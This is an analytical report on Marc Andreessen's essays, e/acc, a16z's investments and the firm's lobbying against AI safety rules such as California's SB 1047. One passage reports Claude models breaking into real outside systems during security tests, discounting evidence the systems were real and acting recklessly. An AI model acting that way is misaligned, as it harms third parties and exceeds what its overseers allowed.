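# Marc Andreessen's influence on AI accelerationism and the opposition to AI regulation

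## Who Andreessen is and what the fight over AI rules was about

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and investor. He co-founded Netscape, whose browser brought much of the public onto the web in the 1990s, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In 2023 he became one of the best-known opponents of AI safety regulation, meaning rules that would make developers of the most capable AI models test for, report or reduce risks of serious harm. That year prominent researchers, the heads of several AI companies and the Biden administration all wanted some version of such rules. By the end of 2025 the White House was trying to stop individual states from enforcing their own. People on both sides credit or blame Andreessen for much of that reversal, though they disagree about how much.

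### From Mosaic to a16z

As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the browser on which Netscape built its business from 1994. According to Meta's *Leadership and governance* page, he became chief technology officer of America Online, which had bought Netscape, and then co-founded and chaired Loudcloud, a software company later renamed Opsware. In 2009, he and Ben Horowitz, the company's chief executive, started a16z. Andreessen joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2008 and still sits on it, as well as on the boards of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the software company Samsara.

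Andreessen gained his audience through essays. In "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011), he argued that software companies would take over one established industry after another, and that the high prices investors were then paying for them were not a bubble. He published "It's Time to Build" in April 2020, after New York City ran short of protective equipment for hospital staff and asked residents to donate rain ponchos. He saw this as a sign that rich Western countries had lost the ability to make what they needed. Neither essay was about AI policy, but when Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, interviewed him in June 2023, Thompson introduced him as "a public intellectual of sorts" and placed his new essay on AI beside those two as a third landmark.

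In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen explained why he writes. For the first fifteen or twenty years of his career, he said, outsiders dismissed the technology industry as trivial, and then they began to call it evil. He thought both charges were wrong and felt that people in the industry had a duty to explain themselves. He also said that people who run companies, invest in them or sit on their boards cannot speak freely, and that he has to wait for moments when his views are "palatable for the people who rely on me". This bears on how to read everything he has published since.

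### The money

Those people include the investors in a16z's funds. A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies and keeps a share of the profit, so Andreessen gains when the companies a16z has invested in rise in value. On 9 January 2026, Horowitz, the firm's other founder, announced in *Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) that a16z had raised over $15 billion, by his count more than 18% of all the venture capital American firms raised in 2025. The largest part, $6.75 billion, was for growth-stage companies, with $1.7 billion each for AI infrastructure and for applications. By the end of August, the growth fund had reached $8.5 billion, according to *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (George and Raghuram, 2026). By then the firm had added a separate $1.1 billion fund for chips, robots and other AI hardware, according to *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B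 AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (Deutscher, 2026).

The fullest list of a16z's holdings comes from a friendly source, McCormick's *The Power Brokers*, written for the firm's own newsletter to mark the January fundraising. McCormick disclosed having advised the firm's crypto arm and having Andreessen as an investor. The piece put a16z's assets under management at over $90 billion. The firm then held stakes in three developers of advanced AI models: OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, and Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. It also owned parts of SpaceX, the self-driving car company Waymo and the weapons maker Anduril. Its biggest position by far was Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses and made up 23% of the net value of all a16z's funds. McCormick's list does not include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

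Some of these bets have since paid out. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the AI coding tool Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Within days, Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The two deals were worth over $8 billion to a16z, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*.

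Andreessen's financial interest in AI is very large, but it is harder to say which rules it gives him reason to oppose. OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for regulation in 2023, and a licensing system that kept out newcomers might have made a stake in OpenAI more valuable. The same system would have hurt the hundreds of small companies in a16z's portfolio, many of which build on models that others release for anyone to download. Meta was then the leading American publisher of such models, and Andreessen sat on its board.

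Critics draw the connection more broadly. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, reviewed 18 of the firm's investments for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies. One of them, Doublespeed, received $1 million from a16z in October 2025 and uses racks of real phones to run thousands of fake social media accounts that pass off AI-generated advertising as the work of ordinary people. Johnston argues that companies like this depend on gaps in the law, and that a16z profits if the gaps stay open. Johnston chose the 18 for their notoriety, so they can't be used to judge the portfolio as a whole. Most of the harms on the list involve consumer protection, fraud or gambling, and have little to do with rules for the most capable models, the issue on which Andreessen entered the argument in 2023.

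Horowitz openly links investing and politics. In the January announcement he wrote that America would probably lose its lead in technology "if we fail to push the policies of the country in the right direction". He presents this as a patriotic duty, and he may well believe it. The policies the firm supports also favor its investments, so its actions don't show whether it is motivated by money, conviction or both.

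### The push for AI safety rules in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Calls for regulation quickly followed.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so promptly. They wanted the time spent on shared safety procedures that outside experts could audit, but no major laboratory paused.

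The first big Senate hearing took place on 16 May, before a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new federal agency that would license AI systems above some level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also called for safety standards and independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, saw no need for a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, based on their risk. At another hearing on 25 July, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a system to test and audit new models.

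On 30 May, between the two hearings, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research. They did not call for any particular law. But because they had signed, politicians could no longer attribute the fear of extinction to outsiders who did not understand the technology.

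President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It relied on a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. GPT-4's training is estimated to have used around a fifth of that amount. The order did not impose a pause or create the licensing scheme that Altman had asked for in May. It also covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and the effects of AI on workers.

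Many scholars and campaigners wanted AI regulated because of biased algorithms, lost jobs or the use of copyrighted work without payment, and some regarded talk of extinction as a distraction or as advertising. Opponents of "AI regulation" in 2023 therefore faced several groups that did not much like one another.

On 6 June, a week after the statement on extinction, Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", which was aimed at the people who feared catastrophe. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen* (Shin, 2023) reports why he wrote it. He told Thompson later that month that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and that demands for laws had got to the point where "I felt like I couldn't just let that continue." He compared the mood to the response to COVID and to the Salem witch trials. He thought the people raising the alarm had never tried to make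 the positive case, and that AI, however powerful, was a "technical development" that responds to prompts.

This is his own account of his motives, but the dates support it. When he published that essay, the United States had no law or executive order on advanced AI, and the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. Even his second long essay of the year, in mid-October, came out two weeks before Biden's order. Andreessen was trying to prevent rules that did not exist yet, while the best-known people in the field were asking for them.

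### Effective accelerationism

A small opposition already existed in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose members believe that technology, and above all AI, should advance as fast as possible. A handful of pseudonymous Twitter accounts launched it in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. The most prominent belonged to "Beff Jezos", who began setting out the philosophy that summer, according to Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer who was by then running a hardware start-up called Extropic. Effective accelerationism's name is a pun on effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with limited resources, which supplied much of the money and many of the people for research on AI risk.

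Verdon's argument starts from the second law of thermodynamics, by which the energy in a closed system spreads out until none of it can do useful work. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter tends to organise itself into forms that speed this up, and that life is one of them, since living things multiply and consume whatever energy they can reach. Verdon concludes that civilisation ought to capture and use as much energy as it can, eventually by spreading to other stars, and that this requires ever more powerful intelligence. Verdon sees capitalism as one such intelligence, because markets process information that no single mind could hold, and expects artificial general intelligence, able to match people at any task, to come next. In Verdon's view, anyone who slows this down is condemning humanity to stagnate on one fragile planet.

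Physicists dispute England's theory, but the larger weakness in Verdon's argument is that even if matter does tend to use up energy faster and faster, it does not follow that people should help it do so. Verdon needs a separate argument that growth in energy use is good, which physics cannot provide. Other critics object to where the doctrine leads, since Verdon has been relaxed about machines one day replacing biological humans. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who organised an e/acc gathering, told Dodds that this would be evolution and not extinction.

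Many supporters ignore the cosmology. Nick Davidov, an investor who also spoke to Dodds, takes e/acc to mean that faster growth produces the resources to repair whatever harm progress does, though he still worries about clerical workers in Pakistan and Indonesia losing their jobs. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates, looked to e/acc for an ally but found only memes, blog posts and people who had put the label on their profiles, with no foundations or conferences. Members were united mostly by their opposition to people who fear AI catastrophe or want to slow AI down, whom they called "doomers" and "decels".

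The word "accelerationism" predates this debate and used to mean something stranger. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land, then at the University of Warwick, described capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that was escaping human control, regardless of the effect on human welfare, and he found this thrilling. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a left-wing version, in which capitalism was holding technology back and socialists should take over its machinery to move beyond it. Verdon and his allies borrowed Land's phrase for the process, "the technocapital machine", but they dropped his bleakness and don't want to move beyond capitalism. They expect the machine to take humanity, or its successors, to the stars.

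E/acc also differs from ordinary optimism about technology. An optimist may believe that AI will do far more good than harm and still want it tested first, whereas e/acc supporters see delay itself as the harm. Andreessen's 2011 and 2020 essays express ordinary optimism. Dodds dates Andreessen's endorsement of e/acc to October 2023, when Andreessen wrote that deaths AI could have prevented, had nobody stopped it from existing, were "a form of murder". The movement was then about seventeen months old.

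### Four tests of influence

Many claims about Andreessen's influence rest mostly on the fact that he said something and the government later did roughly what he wanted. That could have happened even if he had no effect at all. Four questions help separate the stronger claims from the weaker ones.

Dates can show whether Andreessen was the first to make each argument. He was plainly not the first accelerationist, and Montgomery had argued against a new AI agency three weeks before Andreessen's June essay. Andreessen could still have been influential, because people who popularise an idea often matter more than those who thought of it.

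The best evidence that others took up Andreessen's words or arguments is a phrase or line of reasoning that is distinctively his and later appears in a speech, a bill or a veto message. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence than it seems, because Andreessen took some of his own from e/acc. An official who uses the same terms may have picked them up from Verdon's followers, or from the same part of Twitter where Andreessen found them.

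One question is whether Andreessen had access to the people who made the decisions. Meetings, appointments, donations and the work of a16z's lobbyists all count as access. Access gives someone the opportunity to persuade, and it is usually the easiest of the four to document. But politicians tend to give their time to people they already agree with, so frequent meetings may result from shared opinions rather than cause them.

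The most important question is whether the outcome would have differed without Andreessen. The evidence has to be indirect: whether a decision-maker changed course after hearing from him, how close the decision was, and who else was pushing in the same direction. There is a serious case that the outcome would have been the same. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has every reason to take accelerationists seriously as opponents, told Dodds that competition between companies best explains the major events in AI and that ideologies "don't really matter that much". If Hendrycks is right, the industry would have adopted the same politics with some other spokesman.

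It is fairer to judge Andreessen's influence by asking both whether an outcome would have happened without him and whether he made it come sooner, go further or take a different form. The first question alone is too strict. When several rich and well-connected groups want the same thing, any one of them could have done nothing without changing the result, and by that standard none of them had any influence, which is absurd.

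## The written evidence: his essays and the spread of "doomer" and "decel"

Andreessen made his case on AI in two essays, published in June and October 2023. Their dates and wording are fixed, so they are the easiest of his statements to compare with what other people said later.

### The argument of "Why AI Will Save the World"

In the June essay, published on a16z's website, Andreessen begins by defining AI as a computer program that people own and control. He says its value lies in adding to human intelligence, which he credits with lifting humanity out of mud huts, and concludes that developing AI is a moral obligation. He then asks why so many people are afraid of it.

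Andreessen argues that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He concedes that a panic can form around a real problem, but he thinks it makes the problem harder to deal with, and that some people were using the panic over AI to push for new laws. He describes them with an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that bans on selling alcohol had two sets of supporters: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and wanted the legal shops closed. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are executives who would profit if licences kept out startups and open-source developers. He says the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a banking law that was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big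 to fail" and, in his telling, left them much bigger. His worry about licences was fair, since Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three weeks earlier.

Andreessen then lists five risks and rejects four of them: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, cause mass unemployment, or make inequality much worse. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. He still sees no need for new laws, because hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and he wants the people who guard against them to use AI too. But criminal law mostly acts after a crime, against the person who misused the model, and places few duties on the company that released it.

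The last risk he discusses, and the one he calls the greatest, is that China gets ahead and spreads its use of AI to control its population through the networks, loans and apps it exports. He wants American companies of every size to build as fast as they can, with no legal protection for the big ones and no limits on open source. His fear of China winning is hard to reconcile with his claim a few paragraphs earlier that nobody can restrict AI because it is only mathematics and code, and will be everywhere "like air". If that were true, neither country could win. He could reply that a lead of a year or two still matters, but such a lead depends on advanced chips, which are scarce and within governments' power to control.

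### Goals without life

Andreessen writes at length about the motives of people who fear extinction but says little about whether they are right. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and nobody has given one to software, so the idea that AI might decide to kill people is a "category error". He writes that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

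Point Nine, a venture capital firm that also backs AI startups, replied with *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, which endorses everything Andreessen wrote about the benefits but complains that he wrote only one sentence about the danger itself. In *Argument analysis of Andreessen's 'AI Will Save the World' article*, Dawson objected that a system with no will of its own can still act against people's interests, and that whether it is alive has no direct bearing on whether it might kill them.

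The best-known rebuttal came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 13 June, a week after the essay. Patel called it "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build, and thought that a programmer like Andreessen should know better. The engineers who built the Chernobyl reactor, for example, did not want it to melt down. A system also doesn't need to be alive to have goals in the relevant sense. A chess program picks moves that lead towards winning and changes its plan when its opponent gets in the way. A commenter on Dwarkesh Podcast added that developers train language models towards an objective, and that a model may pick up further aims on the way to meeting it.

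Another reader there defended Andreessen with a better argument than his own. This reader took the category error to be assuming that a statistical program is on a path to escaping control because one can imagine it doing so. That was a reasonable claim about the chatbots of June 2023, but it is weaker than Andreessen's because it depends on what AI systems have done so far and not on what they are. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. The models did this even though they weren't alive and had no wish to hurt anyone.

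In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a podcast that a16z posted in August 2025, Andreessen still described AI as best understood as code (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). AI is code, but nobody can predict from that fact what it will do when it runs.

### Who counts as a bootlegger

Andreessen writes that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger", and that readers should judge the statements of professional safety researchers accordingly. By this rule, readers should also discount a venture capitalist who says that AI will save the world and ends by promising his firm's support to the engineers building it. Critics made this point at once. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the tech industry, described AI as the story a16z needed after the collapse of the cryptocurrency boom the firm had promoted. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto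 Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* makes a similar objection to the October essay, which is that investors have more say than anyone else if markets alone decide how people use a technology.

A decent reply is that Yandle's bootleggers profit from restrictions the state places on their competitors, whereas an investor who opposes restrictions asks for no such favour. But a company can also profit from the absence of a rule that would have made it pay for damage it does to others. A factory owner who fights pollution limits, for example, has a financial interest in the outcome without being a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. The charge of self-interest applies to both sides, and readers who allow for it still have to assess the arguments.

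Andreessen says as much himself and promises to judge the arguments on their merits, but he then returns to motives, this time those of the Baptists. He suggests that the ones who build AI are boasting, since to confess guilt for a technology is to claim credit for its power. He says that some of the others warn about AI for the money, and that the rest belong to a cult, which he compares to earlier sects that expected the end of the world. These explanations don't allow for the possibility that Hinton, who had just left a job at Google to warn about AI, did so because the evidence worried him.

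In *The Dial of Progress*, Mowshowitz (2023) tried to explain why an intelligent person would argue like this. He guessed that Andreessen thinks public debate cannot handle nuance, and that society has a single dial which people turn towards more progress or less. On this view, any talk of extinction turns the dial down for housing and energy as well as for AI, so someone who holds it will promote progress by whatever means work and worry little about whether each claim is right. Mowshowitz would turn the dial up as high as it can go, but he still asked Andreessen to stop, because only careful argument could produce rules that guard against the worst risks and leave the rest alone. His explanation is speculation about another person's mind, but if it is right, Andreessen wrote the essay to campaign, and it could have succeeded no matter how many of its arguments failed.

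### What would prove either side wrong

Andreessen also calls the fear of extinction unscientific. He asks what testable hypothesis it rests on, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were nearing a danger zone.

These are good questions. Developers can answer the last one by testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and the people he was attacking had asked governments to require such tests. He treated the lack of an answer as a reason to reject rules that would help supply one. Researchers can also test parts of the larger fear by experiment, such as whether trained systems pursue aims nobody intended, whether they hide this, and whether their developers can correct them.

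His defenders can reply that no number of such results can demonstrate extinction, which nobody could observe and then report. The reader who defended the "category error" point wanted laws to rest on firm evidence. They wrote that nuclear bombs exist and viruses demonstrably spread, but that regulating AI because of an imagined catastrophe was like regulating lasers in case somebody built one that could eat through the earth's core. The real disagreement here is about who has to prove what. People who think the first serious mistake might be the last will not wait for as much proof as people who expect to learn from mistakes.

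Andreessen's own forecasts do no better by his test, because it is hard to think of a result that he would have to count against them. He says that technology doesn't destroy jobs "and never will", and that if AI did replace all human labour, prices would fall to almost nothing and entrepreneurs would create new industries to meet the demand.

### What the manifesto added

In October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) took the form of a creed rather than paragraphs of argument. Fortune (2023) counted the words "We believe" 113 times. The manifesto repeats much of the economics from June but omits the admission that AI will help bad people do bad things. It also adds three things.

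Andreessen argues in his manifesto that AI could prevent many deaths, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down will cause deaths, and that letting people die by preventing AI from existing "is a form of murder". Delay can kill, as it does when a regulator takes too long to approve a good medicine. But murder requires intent, and by the same reasoning avoidable deaths caused by haste would also be murder. Judging which is worse requires estimates of both risks, and the manifesto provides neither.

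Another section of the manifesto lists enemies. Andreessen writes that they are bad ideas, not bad people, and that for sixty years they have served a campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life". The list includes existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Yet, as Axios noted in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), his own firm, a16z, has a written code of ethics, and Meta, on whose board he sits, employed a large trust and safety staff. Axios took the quotation marks as a hint that he objected to what these phrases had come to stand for. If so, he did not say which kinds of risk management he would accept.

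The third addition is an open endorsement of accelerationism, which Andreessen defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He credits Nick Land with the idea of the techno-capital machine but, unlike Land, insists that it works for people. The manifesto's list of "patron saints" includes Land, Adam Smith, the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, and two pseudonymous e/acc accounts, one of them Verdon's. Andreessen had also put "e/acc" in his Twitter name, as 404 Media noticed, and his support exposed the movement to an audience far larger than its own.

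Andreessen says in the text that his philosophy is neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and Meyer seems right, since the essay names socialism as an enemy and looks forward to 50 billion people. a16z has not disowned the essay. On 1 January 2026, it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast from the month of publication in which the founders discuss it.

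### "Doomer" and "decel"

"Doomer" is much older than the argument about AI. In the mid-2000s it referred to people on internet forums who expected oil to run short and industrial society to collapse. Around 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the Doomer into a cartoon of a despairing young man, and journalists soon wrote about "climate doomers" who thought it was too late to stop global warming. E/acc supporters applied the word to people who feared AI. Andreessen did not coin it, and he did not define it when he used it in June 2023, so he must have expected his readers to know what it meant.

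Andreessen used the insult "doomer" often, at least eight times if "doomerism" counts, and he stretched it to cover people who fear extinction, people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and people who expect machines to take their jobs. These groups had little in common and often disliked one another.

The clearest case of somebody taking the word "doomers" from Andreessen came within a day, when Gordon (2023) used it in the headline of *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* in *Fortune*, putting it in quotation marks and attributing it to him. In *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the essay was gaining readers rapidly with help from his 1.2 million Twitter followers. Andreessen very probably introduced the word to many people in business, though nobody has measured how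 many.

Andreessen did not use "decel" in either essay. In the manifesto he wrote of "deceleration" and dropped "doomer". 404 Media attributed "decels" to the effective accelerationists the month the manifesto appeared, and its reporter expected to be called one for criticising him. So the insult was already in use before the event that made it more widely known.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Many onlookers saw the affair as a fight between people who wanted to speed up AI development and people who wanted to slow it down, although the board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid with it. On 20 November the news site TechCrunch wrote that one camp in the AI debate was "sometimes called the 'decels'" and wanted to keep building AI, but more carefully. The passage mentions Musk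 as a signatory of the pause letter but does not mention Andreessen. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) quotes it in a July 2024 note on "decel". TechCrunch's is a milder description than the dictionary's definition, which is someone who thinks progress should be deliberately slowed. The note does not mention that the word is usually an insult.

The vocabulary had reached the White House by August 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. Sacks may have picked up the word from Andreessen, but he could also have heard it elsewhere. He too was a venture capitalist, with many of the same acquaintances and a popular podcast, and "doomer" had been in headlines for two years. The post contains no argument or phrase that is distinctively Andreessen's.

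Meanwhile, the people called "doomers" had begun to use the label playfully. One of Patel's readers answered a comment about "AI doomers and safetyists" by saying they were one. In early 2026, Shapira discussed the "doomer" label in a podcast segment of *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, with a guest from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned of extinction for many years. Shapira also asks guests for their "P(Doom)", their estimated probability of catastrophe, and prints a trademark sign after the question. Even a16z has softened its tone. The summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), an interview a16z posted that April, pairs "AI utopians and doomers" as two groups who both expect change to come too fast.

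Andreessen has a fair claim to have helped spread "doomer", then, and very little claim to "decel".

### A study of executives' essays

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) systematically compares Andreessen's essays with texts by other industry leaders. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 people with power over how companies fund and build AI, collected 32 of their texts published since 2017, and kept 14, two each by the seven who had written most on the subject. The seven are Andreessen, Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

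The "doctrine" of the title is an excessive trust in technology to solve complicated social problems. Pérez-Urbina went through each text sentence by sentence, marking expressions and contradictions of that trust, as well as responses to worries about AI, which range from proposing a law to dismissing the worry as ignorance. Each mark counts for one or two points, adjusted for the length of the text. A text's adherence score is its points for the doctrine minus its points against. Its balance score is the smaller of the two totals divided by their sum, so it ranges from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even split. A text with ten points for and five against would score 5 on adherence and 0.33 on balance.

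Pérez-Urbina rated both of Andreessen's essays as extreme examples of one-sided enthusiasm. The manifesto was among the four texts with the highest adherence, along with later ones by Altman, Khosla and Pichai, and it dismissed other people's concerns more than any other text in the sample. Pérez-Urbina also found it the only one of the 14 that acknowledges no concerns. That is slightly too strong, since Andreessen briefly grants that machines take some choices away from people, and it shows how much the scores depend on one reader's judgement. The ranking is still believable, because the manifesto is plainly more one-sided than Suleyman's essay on containing AI.

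The scores measure the text itself, not whether it persuaded anyone. The manifesto would have received the same score if Andreessen had never published it. Pérez-Urbina says the study does not establish a causal link between what executives write and what happens in society.

The dates are more suggestive of Andreessen's influence. Five of the seven authors became more enthusiastic over time, and the texts in which Altman, Khosla and Pichai moved furthest all appeared in 2024 or 2025, after Andreessen's. Pérez-Urbina names the manifesto among the earlier writings that Altman's "The Intelligence Age" builds on. But the study also gives other reasons for the shift, including better models, a flood of investment, competition with China and Trump's election, and any of these could have moved Altman and Pichai without Andreessen's writing. To separate his effect from theirs, researchers would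 need evidence about readers, such as surveys or experiments that record their views before and after reading him. Pérez-Urbina suggests such studies as one direction for future research.

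## The policy record: what his firm lobbied for and what became of it

Influence on legislators is better documented than influence on readers. From the autumn of 2023, a16z sent legislators regular requests, most of which ended in a report, a vote, a veto or an election result.

### A seat with Schumer and a letter to the Lords

On 24 October 2023, about a week after the manifesto appeared, Andreessen attended a closed meeting on AI held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The roughly twenty guests also included Max Tegmark, the president of the institute behind the pause letter. The plan that Schumer and three other senators published the following May asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and did not propose a licensing agency. That suited Andreessen, but Schumer had already called innovation the "north star" of the effort in June 2023, before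 the meeting.

a16z also sent evidence to a House of Lords committee that was studying large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm defended open-source models, which academics can study without a company's permission, and warned that "overbearing regulations" might hand the lead to China. It seems to have adapted an American text, because its passage on British national security opens by asserting that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

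Another statement in the evidence, about AI "black boxes", caused more trouble. Models get that name because engineers can see every number inside them but usually can't work out from those numbers why a model gave a particular answer. a16z told the Lords that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. If anyone could download a model and understand how it worked, regulators would have less reason to worry about its release. The firm made the same claim that November in an open letter to Biden. Andreessen and Horowitz signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack.

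The claim was false. *Lies and deception* (Lovely and a co-author, 2024), a hostile account of a16z's lobbying, quotes the head of Google DeepMind's research on the problem, who called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Chris Olah, who led similar work at Anthropic, said in 2024 that many challenges remained despite real progress. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, eventually retracted the claim. Carmack also admitted it was wrong and said he had not proofread the letter.

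In February 2024, the Lords committee reported that the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should pay more attention to the opportunities, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the established companies they were meant to restrain. a16z had reason to be pleased with both points. But the committee also wanted action on near-term risks to security and society, and many people with no financial stake in AI worry about regulatory capture.

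### The Little Tech Agenda

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) gave the lobbying a public rationale that July. "Little Tech" is their name for technology startups, as opposed to large established companies. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and repeated Andreessen's June 2023 point about established companies that seek rules to keep newcomers out. They promised to support politicians who help startups, oppose those who don't, and work with anyone in between, regardless of party or any other issue. Within two weeks, both men had endorsed Donald Trump.

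The label is politically useful because few legislators want to be seen hurting small companies, though it understates the interests of a firm that then had over $35 billion in committed capital and a stake in OpenAI. The argument behind it is still serious. A safety audit costs about the same whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand, so a rule that is a nuisance to a large company can ruin a small one. But if that is why large companies support regulation, they should have welcomed the bill that California was then considering.

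### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it with a youth organisation and a progressive non-profit that wanted a public computing cluster. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It drew on Biden's executive order, which set the same threshold for operations, according to lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech.

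Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down and write a safety plan that dealt with "critical harms", such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have submitted their plans to the state attorney general, who could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required companies to have a policy, publish it and follow it.

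### The letter of 2 August

a16z had been attacking the bill in public for weeks when Wiener wrote to complain that its claims were misleading. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a fourteen-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Much of it concerns startups. Ramaswamy wrote that many of them, including several in a16z's portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, so the threshold did not protect them. But a startup can raise that much without spending it all on one model, and a company able to spend $100 million on a single training run can probably pay for a safety plan.

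He also argued that the bill would soon reach many more companies, because training runs were growing about fourfold each year and three existing models, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1, already exceeded its threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold applied only to further training of a model the bill already covered. These three models had been built from scratch, so the bill's higher threshold applied to them. He complained, too, that the bill set no minimum cost or computing power for altered copies of a covered model. He took this to mean that anyone who modified one in any way would be subject to the law.

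The firm had also warned that founders could face criminal charges. The version of the bill then before the legislature required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. *Lies and deception* replies that only people who deliberately lied to the government would have been at risk. Ramaswamy largely conceded this but thought it would do little to reassure executives who had to swear to the size of a danger nobody knew how to measure. He predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless. This is a reasonable criticism of the bill's drafting, but it does not support what dozens of founders claimed in a letter organised by the startup incubator Y Combinator, that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse".

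The argument over open source centered on the shutdown rule. Developers cannot shut down copies of a model that strangers have downloaded, so requiring them to would in effect have banned the release of the largest open models. Ramaswamy read the rule as applying to every covered model, whether or not its developer still controlled it. Wiener answered that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down modified copies outside their control, and that he had amended it to make this clear. Ramaswamy also complained that nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered. That is hard to believe, because a company has to budget in advance for a project costing $100 million.

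Ramaswamy's letter described the bill more carefully than a16z's public campaign did. The firm had told the public that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the listed dangers. Ramaswamy quoted the actual standard, "reasonable assurance", and the bill's statement that this did not mean certainty, but complained that the standard was vague. He also argued that the bill interfered with interstate commerce, and that it was unnecessary because making bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. Andreessen had made the point about existing crimes in June 2023, so at least one of his arguments reached legislators, though in a letter from his own firm.

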